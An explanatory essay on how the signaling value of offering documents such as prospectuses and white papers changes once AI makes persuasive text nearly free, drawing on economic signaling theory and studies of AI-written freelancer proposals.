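# How markets tell legitimate offerings from fraud when persuasive documents cost nothing to produce

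## What investors used to learn from a polished document

A company that sells shares or other investments to the public normally publishes a document about its business, its finances and its plans for the money. Buyers who have never met the founders read or skim that document to decide whether the company looks real. Economists use the word signal for anything a seller does or shows that changes what others believe about its hidden quality or honesty. Good documents used to be expensive to produce, so readers could also infer from one that someone had put effort into it. Generative AI, software that produces text and images on request, now lets an honest company and a fraud produce equally polished documents for almost nothing.

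### Two issuers that look the same

Alder and Birch are two hypothetical issuers, meaning companies or projects that sell an investment. Alder has a working sensor that finds leaks in water mains and needs $10 million to manufacture it. Birch describes the same sensor in much the same words, but it has no sensor, and its owner plans to take the money and disappear. Each company is two years old, with one employee, about $100,000 in assets and no sales.

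Those figures are ordinary for a small public offering in the United States. Regulation A exempts offerings of up to $75 million a year from full registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Analysis of the Regulation A Market*, SEC staff economist Huang (2025) examined the 1,426 offerings that the agency qualified, meaning that sales could begin, between June 2015 and December 2024. The median offering sought $10 million. The median issuer was two years old and had one employee, $0.1 million in assets and no revenue, and only 12% of issuers made a profit. Huang could identify no market on which the shares traded for three quarters of the offerings, so buyers usually had no market price to go by either. A real company like Alder can therefore show investors very little beyond its own account of itself.

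Alder's owner knows which kind of company it is, and the buyers do not. George Akerlof worked out what this does to a market in a 1970 paper about good used cars and bad ones, or "lemons". Suppose that a buyer who knew everything would pay $10 million for Alder's shares and nothing for Birch's, and that buyers who cannot tell them apart think half of all such issuers are frauds. They will offer about $5 million for either. Alder's founder, who knows the shares are worth twice that, may well keep them, while Birch's owner will sell at any price. As honest issuers leave, buyers lower their estimate of those that remain, the price drops again, and more honest issuers leave. Eventually only frauds are selling and sensible people have stopped buying, although many of them would have funded the sensor. As Stafford summarises the result in *When trusted signals collapse*, a useful market can fail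 to form even when there are willing sellers and buyers, because good sellers have no reliable way to show that they are good.

### Who stands behind each kind of document

A prospectus is the document the law requires from anyone offering securities to the public, and named parties are liable for its contents. In the United States it makes up most of the registration statement, Form S-1, that a company files with the SEC before an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *IPO Guidebook* (2026) lists the main contents: a summary, the risks, the use of the proceeds, management's discussion of the results, a description of the business, executive pay, dealings between the company and its insiders, and audited accounts. Regulation A has a lighter equivalent, the offering statement on Form 1-A, which Alder would file.

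A white paper describes a token project to buyers. White papers accompanied initial coin offerings (ICOs), in which a project funds itself by selling newly created digital tokens to the public. During the ICO boom of 2017 and 2018, white papers were voluntary and nobody checked them.

A pump-and-dump needs no offering document. FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, describes three stages in its guide *Avoiding Pump-and-Dump Scams*. The fraudsters first buy up much of the freely traded stock of an obscure, low-priced company. They then promote it, often in an encrypted group chat that people join through an advertisement for an "investment club", hinting that a big contract or technical breakthrough is about to be announced. Once the price has risen, they sell, sometimes within seconds, and the people they persuaded are left holding the shares.

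| Document | Who writes it | Who checks it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospectus, in Form S-1 | Executives, lawyers, accountants and investment banks | Auditors, lawyers for the company and for the banks, SEC staff | The company, the people who sign, the banks that underwrite the sale |
| Offering statement, Form 1-A | The company, with outside lawyers | SEC staff, and an auditor in the upper tier | The company and whoever sells for it |
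| White paper, 2017–2018 | The project's own team | Nobody | The team, if a buyer can find it and prove fraud |
| Pump-and-dump promotion | The promoters, often under a borrowed name | Nobody | The promoters, if the authorities can identify them |

A registered offering goes through quite elaborate checks. The chief executive, the finance and accounting chiefs and at least a majority of the board sign the registration statement. Lawyers for the issuer and for the underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, give the underwriters letters stating that nothing has led them to believe the prospectus contains a material misstatement. The auditors write a "comfort letter" about the numbers. They all do this largely because a buyer in the offering can sue over a false prospectus without proving that anyone meant to deceive.

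Offerings of Alder's size get less outside scrutiny. An issuer that wants $10 million can choose the lower tier of Regulation A, which does not require audited accounts, though about four in five offerings used the upper tier, which does. Huang found an intermediary of any kind in only about half of the offerings. These intermediaries typically work on a "best efforts" basis, selling what they can without buying any shares themselves, so they have less to lose than a bank that buys the shares.

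### What the writing cost, before and after AI

The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* for Form 1-A estimates that the form takes about 717 hours of work. The company does 538 hours, and outside counsel does the other 179 at $600 an hour, for a total of roughly $107,600 in legal fees. For a company with one employee, 538 hours is more than three months of full-time work.

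The SEC estimates that Form S-1 takes 643 hours to prepare, with outside professionals doing three quarters of the work, and it repeated that figure in the Federal Register (2025). At the same $600 an hour, the outside work costs about $289,000. The hours are averages made for a paperwork law and should be taken loosely, because they imply that a tiny company's offering statement takes longer to prepare than a full registration, which is hard to believe.

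Practitioners' figures cover more than the cost of writing the document. Mondaq's *Regulation A+ Offerings*, a guide on a site that carries law firms' articles, warns that legal, accounting, marketing, escrow and technology expenses for a small offering frequently exceed $250,000. That is 2.5% of the $10 million Alder wants, but more than a tenth of the $2.3 million raised by the median issuer that reported any proceeds in Huang's data. Companies going through a full IPO pay far more. According to PwC's *Considering an IPO?*, underwriting fees alone average 4% to 7% of the money raised, and companies also pay lawyers to investigate the business, draft the S-1 and respond to the SEC's comments. Gibson Dunn estimates that the process takes four to six months or longer. White papers have no official estimate of this kind because no regulator prescribed a form for them. A token team could pay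 writers and designers a great deal or hardly anything.

Readers could learn less than one might think from the expense, at least as a sum of money. Suppose Birch spends $107,600 on lawyers and hopes for a take of $10 million, the take being whatever a fraud gains if people believe it. Birch comes out ahead if its chance of success is a little better than one in a hundred, so a confident fraud would pay. Stafford borrows a test from evolutionary theory, that a signal stays reliable only if it costs fakers more to produce than it costs the honest. The hourly rate doesn't meet this test, because lawyers charge Alder and Birch the same.

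Still, the cost was a crude filter. It kept out fraudsters with no cash or small ambitions, and it made running fifty frauds at once impractical. Parts of the process were also probably harder for Birch than for Alder. A lawyer who spends 179 hours on a company is likely to ask to see the sensor. Birch also had to invent two years of contracts, test results and staff and keep them consistent over a long document, while Alder could look up its own history. A detailed document free of contradictions therefore gave readers a modest reason to think better of the issuer.

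Then AI made drafting much faster. In January 2025 the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, David Solomon, told an AI summit that AI could complete 95% of an S-1 in a few minutes. The same job used to take six people two weeks, according to *Goldman Sachs CEO says that AI can draft 95% of an IPO* (Confino, 2025). At normal working hours that is 480 hours, almost exactly the SEC's estimate of outside hours, though bankers don't work normal hours and the match may be luck. Goldman was investing in the technology and declined to comment further. Still, Solomon's claim is specific, his firm earned fees for this work, and the models have improved a great deal in the nearly two years since. The accounting firm KPMG, which sells help with IPOs, is vaguer. Its *IPO prep gets a high-tech makeover* (2025) says that S-1 drafting takes several weeks or months and that generative AI can cut this to "far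 less time".

Much of the text in registration statements was never very informative. After closely reading the AI company Anthropic's filing, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called S-1s "mostly repetitious boilerplate". Solomon said that "the last 5% now matters because the rest is now a commodity".

Alder's legal bill for its Form 1-A would almost certainly be higher than the roughly $5,400 it would owe if the 95% applied to counsel's hours and cut them from 179 to nine. The 95% is a share of the pages, not the hours. To write the other 5%, somebody has to decide which risks are material and whether the claims about the sensor are true. The lawyers also still have to answer the SEC, and Alder still has to pay the auditor.

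For Birch it may be too high. A fraud that never intends to file with the SEC, and only wants a document that looks filed, can skip the last 5%. A language model can also keep its invented history consistent, which it used to have to do by hand. So the cost has probably fallen more for the fraud than for the honest company, and it has fallen in the part of the work that used to be harder for the fraud.

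### Effort, facts and promises

Suppose both documents contain the sentence "Eleven water utilities tested our sensor last year." A reader could once have learned three things from it.

One thing investors learned from a polished document was that someone had put effort into it. Somebody had gathered the information, written a long and coherent account, and paid a designer to lay it out. Readers seldom thought of it that way, but a careful document suggested a careful company, or at least one that had spent time and money before asking investors for money. Now that text is free to produce, a reader can infer almost nothing from two hundred flawless pages about how many hours went into them.

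Investors can also rely on facts they can check, in this case by phoning the utilities. Economists call evidence hard when the receiver can check it and the sender can leave it out but cannot fake it. Birch's software can write the sentence about the tests as well as Alder's can, but it cannot make eleven utilities confirm a test that never took place. A bank balance that the bank confirms to the auditor is hard evidence for the same reason. This protection works only if someone makes the call. Software that writes a prospectus can also write a convincing test report on a utility's letterhead, so the reader has to get the answer from the utility and not from a file that Birch attached. If the number of polished offerings multiplies and the number of people checking them does not, more false claims will go unexamined. How bad these indirect effects get depends on how far the cost of checking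 falls.

The last is a promise that someone can be sued over. If the sentence appears in a signed filing, a buyer who loses money because it was false can sue a named party. Signing carries little risk for Alder, since the tests happened, but it exposes Birch's owner to lawsuits and possibly prison, provided that the authorities can identify the owner and some of the money is left. AI doesn't directly change that exposure, because whoever signs is liable for the text whether a law firm or a chatbot drafted it.

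If a 2017 white paper from an anonymous team had cited the same eleven utilities, it would have shown effort and, if it named them, perhaps given a fact, but it would have made hardly any promise. In a pump-and-dump chat group, from an account that will be gone next week and with no utility named, the sentence is what economists call cheap talk, because it is free to send, nobody can check it, and no penalty follows if it is false. Many buyers treated all of these as roughly the same kind of professional-looking claim, a lazy habit that made some sense while professional looks were expensive. Now Birch can copy all of Alder's words for free. What can Alder still do or show that Birch cannot copy, or could copy only at a loss?

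## How a signal separates honest issuers from frauds, and what free imitation changes

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, answered a question similar to Alder's, with job applicants in place of companies. He asked how an employer can tell able workers from less able ones before hiring them, when every applicant wants to be seen as able. Claims don't help, because the less able will make the same ones. Able workers need something that the others could copy but wouldn't find worth copying.

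### Spence's two groups of workers

In Spence's example, a worker in the weaker group produces 1, a worker in the stronger group produces 2, and the employer pays people what it expects them to produce. Workers can buy education, which here teaches them nothing useful. Each unit costs a weaker worker 1, counting effort as well as fees, and a stronger worker 0.5. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* units is strong, so it pays those people 2 and everyone else 1. Education beyond y* earns nothing extra, and neither does any amount below it, so every worker buys either y* units or none.

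A weaker worker doesn't study if 2 − y* is less than 1, which requires y* to be above 1. A stronger worker studies up to y* if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, which requires y* to be below 2. If y* is 1.5, a weaker worker would end up with 0.5 by studying and 1 by not studying, while a stronger worker gets 1.25 by studying. Only the stronger workers study, so the employer finds after hiring that its belief was right, and the arrangement persists. Economists call an outcome separating if the two types send different signals, and pooling if they send the same one.

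The sorting depends entirely on the signal costing the weaker worker more, a test Stafford borrowed from evolutionary theory. If the costs were equal, workers facing the same wages would all make the same choice.

Spence also found that a useless requirement can last. Suppose half the workers are weak, and the employer assumes that anyone with less than 0.4 units of education is one of them. Workers with 0.4 units get the average wage of 1.5, and workers with less get 1. The education costs weak workers 0.4 and stronger workers 0.2, so everyone gets it for the extra 0.5 in wages. The employer therefore never meets an applicant who would prove its assumption wrong. A polished prospectus may now be a requirement of this kind, since an issuer looks hopeless without one but having one doesn't set it apart.

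### The cheapest signal that works

Any requirement between 1 and 2 sorts Spence's workers equally well, so a requirement of 1.9 wastes effort compared with 1.1. Economists therefore often focus on the least-cost separating outcome, the smallest signal that still deters imitators.

Let D be what a sender gains if the audience believes it is the strong type. Each unit of signal quality costs the weak type k and the strong type h, where h is smaller than k. The weak type gains nothing by imitating once imitation costs it D, so the signal needs a quality of D/k. The strong type pays D·h/k for that signal and keeps the rest of D. The three cases below use D = 10, and the last assumes that the strong type's cost falls in proportion to the weak type's.

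| Weak type's cost per unit (k) | Strong type's cost per unit (h) | Quality needed | Strong type pays | Strong type keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 1,000 | 8 | 2 |

Quality becomes cheaper for both types from the first row to the second, but the strong type pays twice as much because the weak type's cost falls further and the required quality rises fivefold. The strong type's total cost depends only on the ratio of h to k. If a technology made writing a thousand times cheaper for both types, the strong type would pay the same total and its documents would be a thousand times more elaborate.

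No document can be that elaborate, or at least no reader could tell that it was. If readers stop noticing improvements at a quality of 20, a document of that quality costs the weak type 0.2 for a prize of 10, so both types produce it. As imitation gets cheaper, the quality needed to deter the weak type rises until readers can no longer recognize it, and the document stops working as a signal. Spence described a similar obstacle. If workers could buy only one or three units of education, one unit would not keep the weaker group out and three would cost the stronger group too much, so no requirement would work even though education costs the stronger group less.

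These numbers make documents look like a stronger signal than they were. The legal work on Birch's offering would cost about 1% of what Birch hopes to take, so the cost of a prospectus was never close to D.

### The same pattern in models of AI

Two theoretical papers from 2026 add AI to models of this kind, and both predict an effect in the same direction. Neither tests its predictions on data, though Cowgill and colleagues, among others, have studied AI's effect on screening directly.

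*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own to firms that cannot tell the difference. Firms can still rank the workers correctly at any price of AI. But when less able workers buy output, those above them have to submit more to stay ahead, and unless AI is very cheap, the ablest work harder than they would without it. The model's education case is the closest to a prospectus, because the work is valuable only for what it makes others believe. In that case, no worker gains from access to AI, and everyone above a certain level of ability loses.

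As the price of AI approaches zero in this model, the amount that people submit grows without limit, but their total spending on it does not. Everybody now pays the same price for each unit of signal, so h and k are nearly equal, and the cost of standing out uses up the whole gain, which goes to the AI industry. Cetemen and Ozdenoren have to select this outcome from several, because in others the weakest workers pool. They also note that a cap on submissions would force workers to pool at the cap, and that with cheap AI everyone would join the pool. A prospectus has a similar cap, because readers will only read so much.

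*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) uses cover letters as its example. AI saves a weaker applicant more effort than a stronger one, so over some range of quality, the weaker applicant can produce a better letter with AI with less effort than the stronger applicant needs to write one by hand. A slightly better letter therefore no longer identifies the stronger applicant, who must write one good enough to fall beyond that range. If that takes more effort than recognition is worth, both submit equally good letters, the weaker applicant using AI and the stronger writing by hand. In other cases, some weaker applicants match the stronger applicants' letters and the rest give up. Vaccari finds that even when employers can still tell applicants apart, the extra writing can take more effort than AI saves.

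Vaccari then adds a "hard signal", a second kind of evidence that AI is less able to replace, such as a supervised work trial. The stronger applicant's cost advantage is bigger in the trial than in the letter, so the least costly way to stand apart is to use as much of the trial as the employer can offer and rely on the letter only for the rest. In the middle row of the table, the letter alone needs a quality of 10 and costs the strong type 8. Suppose a trial can impose a cost of up to 6 on an imitator and costs the strong type 30% as much. The letter then needs a quality of only 4 to deter imitation. The strong type's total cost is 5, with 1.8 for the trial and 3.2 for the letter. If the trial could impose the full 10, the strong type's cost would fall to 3 and nobody would need an impressive letter. For Alder, the trial might be an afternoon on a leaking main with an engineer the investors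 chose.

Vaccari constructs a case in which more checking leaves an employer less able to tell strong applicants from weak ones. A single company sells the AI, and 95% of applicants are strong. With no trials available, the company makes most of its money from strong applicants who need help with demanding letters, and the employer identifies everybody correctly. Then an outside rule raises trial capacity to 90% of what would separate strong from weak applicants without any letter. Strong applicants now need much less from the letter, so selling to them earns less. The company does better by designing and pricing its product for weak applicants, who use it to match the strong applicants' letters. All applicants then look the same, and the employer can no longer identify the weak 5%.

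The result depends on a lone seller that can tailor its product and prices. When two or more companies offer the same technology at cost, signals in the model reveal everyone's ability. Several companies already sell writing tools, so this exact reversal looks unlikely for prospectuses. The model still supports a more general warning that partial checks change what is profitable to fake, and that whoever sells the means of faking will adjust.

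### Free claims and checkable facts

A signal can also cost nothing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who sends such a signal to a receiver who acts on it, and finds that the sender reveals only which interval the truth lies in. A stock analyst who wants clients to buy slightly more than they should can credibly tell them that a company is good or bad, but cannot credibly rate it 7.3 out of 10, because the analyst would be tempted to say 7.8. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired errors in the proof that such outcomes exist, leaving the theorem intact.) If the two sides' interests are far enough apart, the message conveys no information.

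Alder and Birch are an extreme case. If some sentence made buyers trust whoever wrote it, Birch would write it too, and buyers who understood this would stop reacting to it. Free claims can still be informative when the issuer has no reason to lie. Buyers can believe Alder when it says it makes hardware for water utilities, since it gains little from attracting people who wanted a software company, but they learn nothing from its claim to be honest, because Birch would claim the same.

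Hard evidence works differently, and buyers can learn even from what a seller leaves out. The standard example comes from Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). A seller offers apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can be vague but cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". If there is no label, they assume that the box is empty. A seller with 60 apples therefore writes 60. Economists call this unravelling. Paul Milgrom published the same kind of argument in the same year.

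*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) opens with an investor watching a company present a new share offering, with audited accounts, a forecast that its bankers had reviewed and an impressive demonstration of its technology. By Grossman's logic, that investor should assume the worst about anything the company could have shown but didn't. If Alder names its eleven water utilities and Birch writes only that "several utilities" have tested the sensor, buyers should assume that none have tested Birch's.

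Unravelling works only if buyers are sure that the seller has the evidence, and many honest issuers have none. For example, a one-person company whose real sensor has never left the workshop has no test results to disclose. Birch can hide among such companies because its silence could have the same innocent explanation.

Grossman's argument also assumes that checking is free and that buyers draw the right conclusion. He contrasts a diamond's weight, which a buyer can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because "best" could mean anything. Explaining how the doctor really differs from others might require giving the patient a medical education. Claims about a new technology are often more like the doctor's claim. Some buyers also don't notice when information is missing. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer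 Awareness*, modelled a single firm that could reveal a product's adverse effects, and found that it is less likely to do so the more of its customers are unaware that such effects might exist.

The argument fails if the signal can be forged. If Birch could have faked the test report, it is no better evidence than a claim Birch could make for free, so the buyer still has to call the utility.

Most of what issuers write falls between claims they can freely make up and facts readers can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies this middle ground, where people can lie but face deterrents: the risk that an audit will uncover the lie and bring a penalty, the work of falsifying evidence, and their own dislike of lying. Almost everyone in the model exaggerates. Readers know this and discount every claim, so an issuer who reports the plain truth gets less credit than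 it deserves. The highest claims bunch together, so readers cannot tell apart the senders who make them. Exaggeration and bunching grow as the deterrents weaken, and people come close to telling the truth when the deterrents are very strong.

AI has changed some of the costs on Kartik's list. It has made falsifying evidence much easier, and it may reduce the discomfort of lying for someone who only has to approve a draft, but it has not changed the penalty.

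### From ability to honesty

Spence's weak workers find the signal harder to produce because they are less able, but fraudulent issuers aren't necessarily less able than honest ones. Birch's owner may write better than Alder's and have more money for lawyers, and with the same AI both can produce the same document at the same cost. If they pay the same amount up front, the difference in cost that separates them has to come later, when Birch fails to deliver and Alder delivers.

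Grossman's paper gives an example of such a later cost. Buyers may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but they can easily see whether it breaks down. A seller who promises to pay for breakdowns takes on a small expense if the car is good and a large one if it is bad. The promise costs almost nothing to write, but it can still separate the two sellers as long as the one with the bad car is around to pay.

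The test for an issuer can therefore count costs on both sides of the sale. A signal deters frauds if sending it costs them at least their take, G, with expected later losses included, while honest issuers still find it worth sending. Call this the mimicry condition. Let c be the cost of producing the signal, L the loss that falls on an issuer whose promise turns out false, and p the chance that it falls on a fraud. Honest issuers sometimes suffer the loss by mistake, with a smaller chance e. If V is what recognition is worth to an honest issuer, the condition has two parts:

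- For frauds, c + p·L must be at least G.
- For honest issuers, c + e·L must be less than V.

Suppose Birch's take is $10 million, the document costs $0.1 million and Birch has a one-in-four chance of having to pay for the lie. To deter Birch, the loss must be at least $39.6 million, because a quarter of that is $9.9 million, which with the cost of the document equals the take. Alder has a 1% chance of wrongly suffering the same loss, so its expected loss is about $0.4 million. Including the document, its expected cost is about $0.5 million, which Alder will accept if funding is worth, say, $3 million to it.

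If AI now makes the document free, the required loss rises only from $39.6 million to $40 million, so where the threat of a later loss deterred fraud, it still does so almost as well. The danger is a fall in p, the chance of having to pay. If free documents let frauds multiply while the number of investigators stays the same, and p drops from one in four to one in twenty, the required loss rises to $200 million. A company with $100,000 in assets can't pay that, so the threat won't deter its owner unless the owner has other wealth or fears prison.

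Birch can actually lose only what someone can find and take from it. Putting money or shares at risk in advance solves this problem, because the issuer has already handed over what it stands to lose. A reputation can also serve as the stake if it is worth more than what the issuer could gain from fraud. Spence left reputations out of his model because his workers come to market too rarely to build one, and the same is true of a company that plans to sell shares once and disappear.

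### How much a signal should change an investor's mind

Under the mimicry condition, all frauds are alike. In practice, some stand to gain more than others, some are reckless, and some happen to have a genuine document or a respectable relative who will vouch for them. Investors will therefore rarely find a signal that every honest issuer shows and no fraud does. They need to know the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often honest issuers show the signal than frauds do.

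Imagine 1,000 issuers, of whom 600 are honest and 400 are frauds. If 80% of each group have a polished prospectus, 480 honest issuers and 320 frauds have one. An investor who picks at random from those 800 has a 60% chance of finding an honest issuer, the same as picking from all 1,000, so the prospectus doesn't help separate the two groups. If instead only 8% of frauds can show the signal, honest issuers are 10 times as likely as frauds to have it. Then 480 honest issuers and 32 frauds have the signal, and the chance that an issuer showing it is honest rises to 480 out of 512, or about 94%.

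An issuer without the second signal has only about a 25% chance of being honest, because 120 honest issuers and 368 frauds lack it. This is a milder version of unravelling, and it puts those 120 honest issuers at a disadvantage.

The share of honest issuers in the market matters as much as the ratio. If free documents draw in so many frauds that only 10% of issuers are honest, then 80 honest issuers and 72 frauds out of every thousand issuers show the same signal. An issuer showing it then has about a 53% chance of being honest, even though the signal is as hard to fake as before. Investors would need a second, independent signal. A prospectus, a website and a set of customer testimonials once took three separate efforts to fake, but a fraud with a language model can now produce all three in an afternoon, so an investor who has seen the prospectus learns very little from the other two.

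### Advertising as burned money

One old argument about signals appears unaffected by free imitation, because it doesn't depend on what the seller writes. In the 1970s the economist Phillip Nelson argued that customers can learn something from expensive advertising even if it has no content, since only a seller who expects them to come back can afford it. Milgrom and John Roberts formalized this argument in *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality* (1986). Economists call such spending "burned money".

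Say a company launches a new drink with a campaign that costs 10, and curious customers spend 6 on their first bottles. A good drink earns another 8 from people who buy it again, for a profit of 4. A bad drink earns nothing more, so its maker loses 4. Only the maker of a good drink would pay for the campaign, so customers who notice how much it must have cost can conclude that the drink is good. The campaign works as a signal because the same spending earns more for a good drink than for a bad one.

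This reasoning still holds when content is free to produce. The signal is in what companies pay to show people an advertisement, not in its content, and they still have to pay that however little the advertisement costs to make.

The argument fails for investments for a different reason. Birch doesn't need anyone to buy its shares twice. If a $1 million campaign brings in $3 million, Birch keeps $2 million. Alder has to spend the $3 million on making sensors, and its founder gains only what the business later earns beyond that. Birch gains more from the same campaign and can outbid Alder for advertising space, so heavy advertising of an unknown investment may even be a mild sign of fraud. An issuer that expects to raise money again has something like repeat customers, but then its reputation, more than its advertising, gives investors reason to trust it.

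Burning money also works as a signal only if the audience can tell roughly how much was spent. Viewers of a famous sporting event know roughly what a commercial there costs, but someone who sees a targeted advertisement on a phone can't tell whether the advertiser paid for a hundred views or a hundred million. Reaching a large audience may also stop being expensive if software can run many convincing accounts that spread a message for free.

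Paid advertising did not protect buyers of patent medicines in the United States. *Markets for Rhetorical Services* recounts how pamphlets for remedies such as Dr. Shoop's Restorative, many of them full of lies, at first raised sales. Potential customers then learned that any firm could make fantastic claims whatever the quality of its product. They grew more sceptical as advertising increased, until the market for advertising essentially collapsed. Demand for advertising agencies recovered only after the success of propaganda in the First World War, and the same cycle recurred with later advertising media.

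## What happened to written applications and pitches once AI could write them

In Vaccari's model, weaker applicants use AI to match stronger applicants' letters, so employers learn less from letters. Something similar has happened on Freelancer.com, where people and companies hire freelancers for small digital jobs. The site records every application, how long the applicant spent on it and whom the employer hired, so economists can compare the same market before and after AI could write the applications. The comparison can show only so much about fraud, because most of these applicants were presumably honest, but it is still the most direct evidence of how a document loses its value as a signal.

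### What employers paid for a tailored proposal

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) covers about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications for them. Applicants name a price and write a short proposal. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, they spent an average of a minute and a half reading the job post and writing a reply, so even then the proposal was a signal that took little effort to produce.

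To measure how well each proposal fitted its job, Galdin and Silbert had a language model score it 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the post and understood how complex the task was. The other four covered general quality: relevant skills, experience, correct English and a professional tone. Tailoring counted double, but a proposal scored zero for it if it was almost identical to another by the same person. The scale ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

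Before ChatGPT, improving a proposal by one standard deviation (roughly the typical gap between a proposal and the average one) raised an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67. The average price was $149. Galdin and Silbert tested tailoring and general quality separately and found that employers would pay for tailoring, but general quality made no detectable difference. So at least on this site, correct English and a professional tone did little for applicants even when they had to write proposals themselves.

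Employers had good reason to pay for tailored proposals, because tailoring took time and freelancers who spent more time on a proposal tended to do better work. Among the freelancers they hired, each extra point on the tailoring scale was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating.

| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
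| Average proposal score (0 to 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut with the same effect as a one-standard-deviation better proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Higher chance of a five-star job per point of score | 1.7 percentage points | None detectable |

The "after" figures in the last three rows come from jobs posted after late March 2024. By then Freelancer.com had been offering its own one-click proposal-writing tool for almost a year. Proposals from that tool scored 11.9 on average. Before ChatGPT, the highest-scoring proposals had won jobs nearly four times as often as the average one. Afterwards an applicant's chances were about the same at every score.

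Once AI could write the proposals, their scores became more spread out but stopped reflecting applicants' effort. Among applicants who used the site's AI tool, those who spent longer got lower scores. Time spent still predicted good work almost as well as before, but employers could no longer tell from a proposal how long the applicant had spent on it.

### A simulated market without the signal

Galdin and Silbert used a simulation to estimate how this affects who gets hired. They built a model in which able workers find it easier to write tailored proposals, as in Spence, and fitted it to the data from before ChatGPT. Then they removed the proposals, so that applicants could compete only on price and on visible facts such as their record on the site. In this simulated market, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers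 lose partly because they tend to have higher costs and so can't win by bidding low.

These percentages come from a simulation that assumes proposals are worthless, whereas real proposals kept more than half of their dollar value. Galdin and Silbert also didn't estimate the ability of the people employers actually hired after ChatGPT, because their method relies on the signaling that had broken down. The observable changes in the real market were much smaller. Employers filled jobs at 97% of the earlier rate, and freelancers completed them at 99% of the earlier rate. The average winning price fell from $113 to $108, close to the 5% fall in the simulation, but the match may be a coincidence because AI was also changing coding work itself in those years.

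### One new tool and millions of letters

Cui, Dias and Ye, in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025, figures revised November 2026), looked more closely at the arrival of the site's own writing tool. Freelancer.com launched the tool without notice on April 19, 2023, for members on plans costing $8.95 a month or more. Employers couldn't see who had it. The researchers compared how applications changed among freelancers with and without access. They measured tailoring more simply than Galdin and Silbert, by how many distinctive words a letter shares with the job post.

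Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and using it raised tailoring by 1.31. Freelancers who used to write generic letters gained the most. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, by about 5%. That estimate is shaky because it fails checks that Cui and colleagues ran, and because they had to assume that the effects of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released only a month earlier, had already settled.

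The effect on the whole market is much clearer. Across 5.8 million applications, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the AI tool launched, and the correlation between tailoring and job offers disappeared, even though the tool had written only about 17% of the letters.

The link between letters and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool, and by 36% for letters written without it. Some of the letters written without the tool probably came from ChatGPT, but the rest were by people who wrote their own and got less credit for it. In the first version of their paper, Cui and colleagues explained this with a simple model. An employer who can't tell which letters AI improved discounts every letter by the size of the improvement times the chance that AI was involved. That chance is higher for better letters, so the best letters are discounted most,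 including those written without AI.

Employers who had hired on the site before adjusted faster. For them, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51%, compared with 28.5% for newcomers.

When deciding whom to contact, employers put 22% more weight on an applicant's reputation score, which summarises past work and reviews on the site. This may not have helped them much, because Galdin and Silbert estimated that visible facts about applicants, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the differences in ability that proposals used to reveal. Relying on reputation also favours established freelancers over new ones. Still, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, pay or completed jobs in the five months after the launch.

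*Labor Market Signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026, accepted by the Journal of Labor Economics) reports two field experiments with cover letters. AI improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but the applicants didn't get more interviews. The improvements were mostly in the standard passages, which recruiters don't care much about. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI put more value on good letters written without it.

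The Tilburg experiments used ChatGPT 3.5. Niccolò Zaccaria, one of the four researchers, calls the results a conservative estimate for that reason in *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*, a news item on the website of the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics. He is probably right, because today's models can do much more than fill in standard passages.

### When AI makes a pitch more informative

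*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) models when AI makes documents less informative and when it doesn't. In the model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the sender's effort, expertise, luck and, if AI is available, a boost from AI. The reader wants to know the sender's expertise but sees only the total.

AI improves some people's pitches more than others'. If everyone got the same boost, the reader could subtract it and learn as much as before. If the size of the boost is unrelated to expertise, it adds noise, because an excellent pitch may come from an expert or from a novice who is good at using ChatGPT. If novices gain more than experts, the two groups' pitches become harder to tell apart. The reader can end up better informed only if experts gain a lot more than novices.

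The number that decides this is the covariance between expertise and boost. It is positive if people with more expertise tend to get a larger boost, and negative if they tend to get a smaller one. Cowgill and colleagues prove that AI makes readers more accurate only if the covariance lies outside a certain range around zero. In one of their illustrations, expertise and luck each have a variance of 1, and the boost has a variance of 2. Working through the formula with those values gives the reader's average squared error in each case:

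| Situation | Covariance | Reader's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0.50 |
| Novices gain more | −0.5 | 0.92 |
| Boost unrelated to expertise | 0 | 0.75 |
| Break-even point | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Experts gain much more | 1 | 0.33 |

A slight advantage for experts is therefore not enough. In theory, AI could also help readers if it favoured novices so heavily that a poor pitch became a sign of expertise, but with these variances the covariance cannot be negative enough for that to happen.

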